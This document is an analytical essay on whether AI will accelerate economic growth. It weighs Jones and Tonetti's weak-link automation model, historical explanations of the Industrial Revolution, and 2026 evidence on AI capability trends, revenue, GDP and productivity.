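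The formula behind these figures holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the office workers whom AI replaces stayed at home. If they all moved into jobs AI can't do and were as good at them as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%, assuming a third of GDP goes to office workers, a third to other workers and a third to capital. In the 95% case, if all the freed workers and machines could move to the remaining tasks, output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. These are upper limits, because few accountants would make equally good electricians. The adjustment makes little difference for software, which is too small a part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's long-run projections do let workers move, so this assumption affects only the simple calculations.

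### How easily tasks replace each other

The evidence for a low σ comes partly from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since the 1970s, but by Jones and Tonetti's measure only about 3% of American business income goes to computers. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has fallen since. This is what a σ below 1 predicts, and it happened even though people were finding new uses for computers, which should have pushed the share up.

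The other evidence comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital when wages change. One review of this research argues for an average elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ, because firms that face higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

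Both kinds of evidence support a σ below 1 fairly well, but they don't establish a precise value. The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 matters little for software but a great deal once most tasks are automated. With 95% of costs automated, output can grow to at most 3.6 times its original level if σ is 0.3, and 20 times if σ is 0.5.

### How much automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to American growth, using accounts for the whole private business sector and agriculture since 1950, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, production requires a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper.

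One result is that the switch to a machine adds nothing to productivity when it happens. Suppose a worker does a task for $100, and the cost of doing it by machine falls by 4% a year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $100, so it saves nothing at first. Ten years later, the machine does the task for $66. The gain from automation is that the task has moved from workers, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In the model, this gives:

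productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline, which covers improvement by workers and all other sources, is about −0.1% a year for private business. Capital earned 35% of income on average, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performed. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 and subtracting 0.1 gives about 1.2% a year, the actual growth of total factor productivity.

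Jones and Tonetti then ask how much growth would have been lost if no more tasks had been automated after a certain year, but machines and workers had kept improving at their historical rates.

| Sector | Year automation stops | Machines' lead over workers, points a year | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 20% |
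| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 50% |

Private business loses so much because the tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become extremely cheap. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%, so better machines would have added almost nothing. The industries lose less partly because their automation stops 37 years later.

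The 87% depends on what counts as automation. If automation means only the moment a task switches to machines, its contribution is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the contribution at around half. The thought experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same pace, even with no new tasks to apply them to. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would probably have shifted.

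### An AI tool counted the tasks

No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks per sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

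The finding that machines improve much faster than workers depends heavily on that 1.7% automation rate. The method takes the growth of output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income (2.3% a year), and subtracts the part due to workers concentrating on fewer tasks. When σ is 0.3, that part is 1.43 times the automation rate, or about 2.4%, which leaves the −0.1% baseline. If the true automation rate was half as high, the baseline rises to 1.1%, and machines' lead over workers could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The choice of σ matters less. At 0.1, the lead is at least 2.2 points and the loss from stopping automation in 1950 is at least 57%.

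An error of a factor of two is plausible for a first attempt of this kind. The published ChatGPT instructions for the motor industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much the answers vary, but checking whether the answers are right would require comparing them with historical records or expert judgement.

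The paper's estimates changed between its January and March versions. In the January version, machine productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity, and stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. In the March version, the gap is at least 3 points, and stopping automation would have eliminated 87% of productivity growth.

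### From 2.5% growth to infinite income

In their model of future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas feedback loop, in which part of the extra output from automation funds research that further improves the machines. They assume that ideas get harder to find about as quickly as Bloom and his co-authors estimated.

In the first projection, AI continues the past automation of American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes almost no visible difference over the next 75 years. If they will, growth eventually explodes, and income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to Balsinde's summary. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti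 assume is 0.5% a year.

The second projection assumes that the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The starting growth rate is about twice the actual long-run rate, so the projection is a thought experiment about speed. If the same process began in 2026, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

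Newer slides by Jones, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, name the second case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and give slightly different numbers.

| Version | Income above trend in 2040, past continues | Income above trend in 2060, past continues | Growth in 2040, computer-like economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 draft | 4% | 19% | – |
| March 2026 draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 slides | 4% | 15% | 13% |

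The slow projection has changed little, even though the estimate of machines' lead over workers fell by about two fifths between January and March. The choice between the two cases matters far more than any of the revisions. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between, which is consistent with almost every forecast in the debate except explosive growth within the next decade or two.

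That range is still more informative than most earlier arguments about bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that people who expected a scarce input to stop explosive growth rarely calculated how much acceleration that input would still allow. Even in the slow projection, weak links delay acceleration but don't prevent it.

### Why Jones expects a slow acceleration

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones accepts that growth may accelerate, but he expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

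In his slides, he also applies the argument to single jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides read scans, and cheaper scan-reading makes that other work more valuable. Another example in the slides is self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a desert race in 2005. In the February version of his slides, he still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

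He thinks the harm may come sooner than the gains, because a chain works only if every link does, so an attacker has to break just one. An AI system that is superhuman at programming alone would add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to break into the financial system.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers that Jones and Tonetti put into it. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds little in the January draft that is specific to AI. The data cover decades in which machines could take over particular jobs, such as welding or payroll, but could not learn general reasoning. Coey argues that progress in the last three to five years should change our view of the numbers assumed to be fixed in the model. For instance, AI might make ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier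 work.

One of Coey's objections is that each new idea in the model improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, so companies have a strong reason to work on that task in particular. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, supports this with a model in which machines learn from data. When tasks can't easily replace each other, investment flows towards those with the least data, and automation keeps rising.

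However, high rewards have not always led to automation. Teaching, nursing and building have been expensive for decades and remain hard to automate. The past automation rate already reflects companies' efforts to automate such tasks, so the objection holds only if AI makes those efforts more successful than before. That is plausible for work that depends on judgement or language, but less obvious for manual work.

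Companies can also reorganise work so that they no longer need the slow task. Shipping lines packed goods into containers, which removed most of the handling dockers did, instead of building machines to carry sacks and crates. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by defining tasks broadly, so that a container crane is a new way to load a ship. But their forecast assumes that such changes will arrive at about the past rate, or at the rate seen in computing. Coey suggests that people and AI could also do the slow task together. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out this possibility, such as a teacher who teaches more effectively with AI, because it assumes that better machines never improve a worker's skill at a task.

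Coey would also add digital workers as a separate input that can multiply through investment. This changes the model less than it seems to, because its capital already grows through investment and can fully replace people at any automated task. The effect depends on whether digital workers can do the tasks that people still do.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, bases his criticism on robots, which he expects to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster case. The accounts end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show the effect of AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon rewire an old building or calm a patient with dementia at night. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 machines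 will outperform people at whichever of those tasks growth requires.

McCluskey's point about the data is good, but his evidence about robots is much weaker. He relies mainly on AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and assumes that this progress will extend to physical ones. He also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That seems too strong, because energy, land and materials could then become the weak links, and σ would determine how much they limit output. He expects such limits himself after 2030. Jones and Tonetti's model includes only workers and capital, so its full-automation case may be too optimistic.

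Adding a missing bottleneck to a growth model can raise the forecast as well as lower it, as a speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours points out. The bottleneck might stop growth that the old model allowed. But if it was already slowing growth in the past, removing it could lead to more growth than the old model predicted.

### The rate at which people's tasks pass to machines

Jones and Tonetti derive a rough formula for whether automation leads to explosive growth. It applies when machines take over ever more tasks but never quite all of them:

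Φ = (worker improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. Workers improve by 0.5% a year, and total output initially grows by 3% a year. With the measured automation rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.3, Φ is very close to 1, and the full model gives 0.95. Growth would then settle at about 19% a year, but only after centuries. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4%, Φ is about 2, so growth would explode.

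The dividing line is an automation rate of 1.75% a year, almost exactly the rate ChatGPT reported for American business. A σ of 0.5 lowers the line to 1.25%, and a σ of 0.2 raises it to 2%. So we can't yet tell from the model which side of the line the economy has been on. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson and his co-authors that also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

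The most useful measurement would therefore be how quickly machines take over people's remaining tasks in actual production. By the ChatGPT count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. That share would fall to 16% by 2033 at the past rate, or to 13% at the computer industry's rate. If McCluskey is right, it should be close to zero by then for the tasks that growth requires. His forecast would be easy to distinguish from the others within a decade, but telling 16% from 13% would take a much better count than the present one.

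AI's share of income would provide a separate check. If that share keeps rising while AI gets cheaper, AI is taking on new tasks faster than its old ones lose value. If it falls, AI is repeating the decline in computers' share of income. A few years of data could mislead, since the computer share also rose for several years in the late 1990s before its long decline.

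## Whether the Industrial Revolution can serve as a precedent

The Industrial Revolution is the best-documented lasting jump in growth, and forecasts of another jump nearly always rely on it. Its usefulness as a precedent depends on what caused it. If growth sped up because the economy had become large enough, a still larger economy might speed up again, but we can learn much less about AI if the cause was that coal happened to lie near English towns. Historians still disagree about the cause, and their main explanations are incentives, scale and luck.

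### Incentives to use machines and to invest

Robert Allen argues that machines that replaced workers paid off first in Britain because wages were high there while capital and energy were cheap. History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* gives his example of the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. Investing in one made sense in England but not in France.

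Suppose a machine costs £60 a year to own and run, and saves 100 days of work. At a wage of £1 a day, its owner gains £40 a year. At 50p a day, the owner loses £10, and nobody has a reason to buy the machine or improve it.

If Allen is right, firms will use AI first where workers are expensive and computing is cheap. If AI then lowers wages, firms will have less reason to automate the remaining work. They will have more reason to do so if AI makes the remaining human tasks more expensive, as the weak-link argument suggests.

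The reviewer in History Today finds Allen's account too simple. Many inventions of the period did not obviously save labour. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, objects on theoretical grounds to explanations like Allen's. A firm that has found its cheapest mix of inputs gains as much from saving a pound on materials as from saving a pound on wages, so high wages alone don't explain why inventors looked for ways to save labour. High wages do help explain why firms bought labour-saving machines once these existed, which is more relevant to AI.

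In 1989, Douglass North and Barry Weingast attributed growth to investors' confidence. They argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises credible because Parliament could now enforce them. But English productivity began to rise almost a century earlier. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the reforms may have helped later growth, but suggest looking for the origins of growth in earlier changes, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing, the spread of literacy, and expanding trade.

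An AI acceleration could begin under existing laws if institutions can follow growth, as the timing in England suggests. But if good institutions have to come before growth, governments could hold back an acceleration by failing to settle who owns what and who is liable for mistakes.

### The scale of population and knowledge

Oded Galor developed a theory with David Weil in which population matters most. A larger population produces faster technical progress. Faster progress makes education more valuable, because educated people adapt more easily to new methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. Population growth no longer absorbs the gains from new technology, so income per person rises.

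Under this explanation, further acceleration depends mostly on scale. AI systems could add to the number of researchers, and a company can copy a trained system without paying to educate each copy. The later part of Galor's theory is a weaker guide, because growth in his account made schooling more valuable, whereas AI might make it less valuable.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises what he calls useful knowledge. People can discover by trial and error that a method works, but they can improve it much further if they know why it works. In his account, the Enlightenment encouraged Europeans to look for such explanations and share them with craftsmen. The economist Chris Blattman summarises the argument as saying that ideas came first and that incentives and demographics were secondary, and notes that Gregory Clark was not persuaded.

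In Mokyr's view, the stock of knowledge matters more than the number of people. AI would speed up growth if it found explanations that engineers could build on, and if people tolerated the disruption that followed. An AI that made good predictions no one understood would probably add less.

Knowledge explains the timing of industrialisation better than its location. Crafts notes that the decisive inventions in cotton spinning were technically simple, and that France had a strong scientific record. France also granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century.

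### Luck with resources and inventions

Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the Yangzi Delta, one of the richest parts of China. O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, credits him with being the first to ask why England did not turn out like the delta. Pomeranz argued that living standards in the two regions were similar well into the eighteenth century and that both were running short of land. He argued that England escaped the land shortage because it had accessible coal and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas.

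The energy figures support the claim about coal. England and Wales used 28 times as much energy in 1850 as in 1560, but only 2.5 times as much from sources other than coal. AI would resemble coal if it replaced scarce human labour as cheaply as coal replaced scarce land. But the size of an economy does not guarantee that the next scarce input will have such a substitute.

Crafts goes further and asks whether Britain had any advantage at all. He treats invention as an uncertain search, in which demand and scientific knowledge change the odds but don't determine the result. A single outcome therefore can't show that Britain was more likely than France to industrialize first. Similarly, Walsall, a minor football club, beat Arsenal 2–0 in the 1932–33 FA Cup, but that result doesn't show that Walsall was the better team.

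Crafts reproduces figures from the economic historian Walt Rostow to show how alike the two economies were. The last three rows below are Rostow's totals divided by population.

| | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total production, 1700–1780 | 69% | 67% |
| Growth in industrial output, 1700–1780 | 354% | 97% |
| Growth in income per person, 1700–1780 | 27% | 29% |
| Cotton used per person, 1780 | 0.4 pounds | 0.8 pounds |
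| Iron output per person, 1780 | 5 kg | 7 kg |
| Foreign trade per person, 1780 | £0.90 | £2.60 |

The growth rates give little reason to expect Britain to industrialise first. French inventors also came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But Britain was well ahead per person in cotton and trade, so the two countries may have been less evenly matched than Crafts suggests.

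He separates the question of why Britain came first from the question of why industrialisation began in the eighteenth century. In 1700, the chance that somebody in Europe would make the decisive inventions by 1800 could have been close to 100%, even if nobody could have predicted who. An early success could make further successes more likely, so a country's lead in 1790 doesn't prove it had better odds in 1740. Similarly, luck could decide which company or country leads in AI even if an acceleration is very likely.

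Luck may also affect the date. Blattman suggests that Britain's lead could be pure chance, since 50, 100 or even 200 years is a short time in the history of technology. Treating such periods as short is reasonable over millennia of history, but a delay of 100 years would push an AI acceleration well past 2100.

### What two accelerations can show

Even if the causes remain unclear, we can count how often growth has accelerated. Suppose there have been two accelerations since 10,000 BCE, one with farming and one with industry. If each unit of history has the same chance of producing one, then:

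chance of another = 1 − (1 − 2/N)^n

Here N is the number of units so far and n is the number still to come by 2100. The unit could be a year, a birth or a doubling of world output.

| Unit | So far (N) | By 2100 (n) | Chance of another acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 12,000 | 74 | 1% |
| Births | about 110 billion | about 9 billion | 15% |
| Doublings of world output | 16 | 3 | 33% |

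The example is only illustrative and contains no information about AI. Estimates from the same two events differ by a factor of nearly thirty because each unit implies a different theory of what causes accelerations. Before 1500, world output took about 1,500 years to double, on average. At 3% growth, it now takes about 23 years. A one-in-eight chance of an acceleration per doubling therefore meant a chance of less than 0.01% a year in the farming era, but means about 0.5% a year today. Counting in doublings assumes that larger, faster-growing economies are more likely to accelerate.

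Explanations based on scale support counting time in births rather than years. Counting in years makes more sense if accelerations depend on accidents that are no more common now than in ancient times. Crafts's idea of an uncertain search falls somewhere in between, because chance affects what is found, but a larger population has more people who can search for inventions, and counting births roughly measures their number.

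The inputs are also uncertain, though they matter less than the choice of unit. Roodman's series contains about fifteen and a half doublings up to 2019, so sixteen by now is about right. Three more doublings by 2100 would require average growth of 2.8% a year, which may be too high. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses a baseline without AI in which growth in world income per person gradually falls to 1.8% a year by 2100. If that growth averages 2% and population reaches about 10 billion, output doubles about 2.4 times, and the chance falls from 33% to 27%.

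The yearly method depends heavily on the starting date. If the count begins two million years ago, as in Hanson's model, the yearly method gives a chance of less than 0.01%, while the doubling method still gives about 21%. With the original sixteen doublings and only industrialisation counted as an acceleration, the doubling method gives 18%.

Two events are also a very small sample. The usual 95% range is about 5% to 77% for the doubling method and about 0.1% to 4% for the yearly method. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice of unit matters more than the small sample. Two events can't show which unit is right, and the later industrialisation of other countries adds little evidence, because those countries could copy Britain.

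### A projection from three industrial revolutions

Ye and colleagues use past revolutions more directly. They add AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, to study how AI would affect warming. In one version, AI resembles earlier information technology, and world income per person grows by about 2.1% a year from mid-century. In the other, AI causes a new industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100.

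The second version calculates the factor by which each of three past revolutions multiplied growth. The last column shows the baseline growth of 1.8% multiplied by each factor.

| Revolution | What they measure | Before | After | Factor | Growth in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 1760–1840 | English productivity | 2% a decade | 5% a decade | 2.5 | 4.5% |
| Second, about 1870–1914 | World income per person | 0.54% a year | 1.20% a year | 2.24 | 4.0% |
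| Third, after 1970 | World income per person | 1.20% a year | 2.50% a year | 2.08 | 3.7% |

They then set the model so that AI multiplies growth by about 2.3, the average of these factors. The 4.1% is therefore an assumption drawn from history, and the model can't be used to test it.

The first factor compares rates of productivity growth in England, whereas the other two compare growth in world income per person. It also counts 1760 to 1800 as pre-revolution years, because the slower phase in the English estimates lasts until 1800.

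The third factor has a more serious problem, because growth slowed just when the digital revolution is supposed to have doubled it. By Bolt and van Zanden's figures, world income per person grew by 2.9% a year between 1950 and 1970, but only 1.7% a year between 1970 and 2000. From 1970 to 2016, growth averaged about 2.0% a year, which is 1.4 times the 1900–1970 average but only 0.7 times the 1950–1970 average.

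In Bolt and van Zanden's data, growth reached 2.5% only after 2000, and about two thirds of that came from poorer countries catching up. American income per person grew no faster after 1970 than in the fifty years before, so the growth rate at the technological frontier changed by a factor of about 1 in the third revolution.

The second factor is also smaller at the frontier. British income per person grew by about 1.1% a year between 1820 and 1870, and American income per person by 1.7% a year between 1870 and 1900, which gives a factor of about 1.5. The frontier factors, applied to the same baseline, imply growth of 2.7% and 1.8% in 2100, instead of 4.0% and 3.7%.

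A growth rate of 4.1% may still be a sensible middle scenario, but these revolutions give it little support. The choice of comparison also limits how high the forecast can go. Ye and colleagues compare neighbouring periods and get factors slightly above 2, which are too small to turn 1.8% growth into explosive growth. Hanson compares whole eras and gets a factor of sixty or more for industrialisation.

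### The case against inevitability

Some writers use history to argue that AI is certain to transform society. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this argument from Henry Adams to Kurzweil and today's technology executives. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over AI's inevitability depends on philosophical assumptions about history that technical expertise can't settle.

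Anyone arguing that human-level AI is coming soon has to establish three claims: that machines can have real intelligence and we can recognise it, that the process of historical change stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. They would have to be certain of every claim to call the outcome inevitable.

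Expert surveys don't fully solve the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in his book *Superintelligence* to avoid relying on Kurzweil's historical laws. But Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents to those surveys came from conferences that the surveys' creators ran. People who already take advanced AI seriously are also more likely to answer such surveys.

Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures. Growth stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovations multiply faster. They associate exponential progress with the accelerating case, but steady growth of 2% a year is also exponential. A sceptic who expects steady growth to continue therefore has to defend exponential growth too, so the association makes the burden of proof on those who expect acceleration look heavier than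 it is.

They also examine sceptics' forecasts. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to American internet use and predicted that use would settle at around 72%. It has since reached about 92%. Forecasts that assume growth must level off can be as misleading as those that assume it will continue indefinitely.

Fisher and Severini's argument works well against claims of inevitability, but much less well against probabilistic claims, such as Davidson's estimate of a 30% chance of explosive growth this century. They accept that these weaker claims can be defended, but worry that belief in inevitability can help fulfil itself, because companies and governments that expect an AI race will spend heavily to win it. That spending could bring a technology sooner, but only if the technology is feasible.

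One reply is that refusing to use any precedent amounts to assuming that growth will continue at its current rate. A government planning pensions for 2060 still has to assume some growth rate. If it rejects the Industrial Revolution as a guide and assumes 2%, it is using the last 150 years as its precedent, and it has to justify that choice too.

The reply is too strong if it means everyone has to choose a single precedent. By 2060, income would roughly double with 2% annual growth and nearly quadruple with 4.1%. The government could check whether its pension plan works at both rates without deciding which is more likely.

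## What AI's record up to 2026 shows

Historical comparisons allow a wide range of growth rates, so we should check whether AI has begun to change the current rate. AI's measured abilities and sales double within months, but US output per hour of work would take about 33 years to double at its latest growth rate.

### AI's trends beside the economy's

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This task horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested three years later. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because none of its tasks are longer than that.

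The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put it at 89 days for models since 2024, but about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. METR later corrected recent values down by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates about four months, as does Anthropic. In a year, the horizon would grow 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days, eightfold if every four months and 3.6-fold if every 196 days. At those rates, going from two days' work to a month's would take about 10, 13 or 21 months.

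The horizon can also rise much faster than usefulness. A model with a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work completes half of the tasks that take 6.6 hours. If that chance falls to 1%, the horizon rises to 69 hours. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on this type of task, and the model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

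The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Whether a constant gain in points counts as constant progress depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but as Ord notes, the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Progress on both METR's and Epoch's measures sped up around 2024, but neither measure shows doubling times continually getting shorter, as hyperbolic growth requires.

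Revenue figures are less reliable. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue was over $20 billion for 2025, and in September 2026 Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which overstates the past year's sales for a company growing this fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that, over a longer period, the leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

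| Measure | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task horizon | 3.6-fold to 17-fold | 3 to 6.5 months | Outside tests |
| AI companies' revenue | About threefold | 8 months | Company statements and press reports |
| Investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 77% | 15 months | Companies' plans for 2026, of about $725 billion |
| American output per hour | 2.1% | 33 years | Official statistics |
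| World output | A little over 3% | About 22 years | International Monetary Fund, 2023–2025 |

### AI in the growth figures

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.4%, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) includes a chart showing growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

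AI's clearest contribution so far is the building of data centres. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports a first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. But GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 on a server with $70 of imported chips, the purchase adds only $30 to American GDP. Rainey also reports that home building fell by 3.3% because data centres crowded it out, whereas *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Consumer spending grew at 3.8%, so AI investment accounted for only part of the growth.

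Building a data centre raises output before anyone uses it, as laying track did in the railway boom, so productivity is a better test than output of whether AI helps people produce more. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

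That improvement counts somewhat against Gordon's expectation of continued slow growth. If AI had caused all of it, AI's contribution of 0.7 percentage points a year would match Aghion and Bunel's median estimate. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and productivity grew slightly faster during the computing boom of the late 1990s. The figure is also sensitive to revisions. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought.

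Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause, although we would expect a fall if machines were taking over people's tasks.

### How long revenue can keep tripling

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year at the reported rates, which is about 0.1% of world output of roughly $120 trillion at current prices. If their revenue tripled every year, it would reach nearly a tenth of today's world output after four years. The next table also assumes that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and that every dollar of AI revenue is extra output.

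| Year | AI revenue, as a share of 2026 world output | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2028 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| 2029 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 2030 | 8.1% | 8% |
| 2031 | 24% | 16% |
| 2032 | 73% | 37% |

For the first two years, the effect on world growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary boom, as with the small, fast-growing sectors in Hanson's model.

Sectors normally slow down well before that. They run out of customers who gain most from the product, and part of their revenue replaces other spending. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and spends $1 million less on junior lawyers, total output rises only when those lawyers find other work. Falling prices also make revenue harder to increase. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cites estimates that the price of a given level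 of AI performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If prices fall fivefold, customers have to buy fifteen times as much for revenue to triple. Companies can avoid some of the fall in prices by selling better models for more.

Investment sets a firmer limit. The four technology companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of world output. If that amount tripled every year for four years, it would reach nearly half of today's world output, but all investment worldwide, including houses and roads, is only about a quarter of output. Revenue could keep tripling only if companies earned far more from each dollar of equipment.

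Effective computing for AI could keep growing for a while without any increase in spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these would provide about 4.5 times as much effective computing each year. It is less clear whether customers would pay for that much more AI.

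If AI revenue growth did not slow, the revenue would come from money that now goes to workers, or from producing a great deal that nobody produces today. It would pass 2% of output, software's share of the American economy, in the third year. AI's share of income, unlike that of computers, would grow as its price fell, a sign that it was still taking on new tasks.

### Wide use and modest output

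The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of firms would use it by about 2031, less than a decade after ChatGPT's release. American factories took from the 1880s until about 1919 to get half their power from electric motors. AI is spreading faster, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a firm can count as a user if a few employees draft emails with AI, while the factory figure measures the share of power that motors supplied.

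Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a public record of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

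| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. By a rough calculation, if the elasticity is 0.25 and writing code makes up half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would raise releases by only 26%.

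Demirer and colleagues also studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

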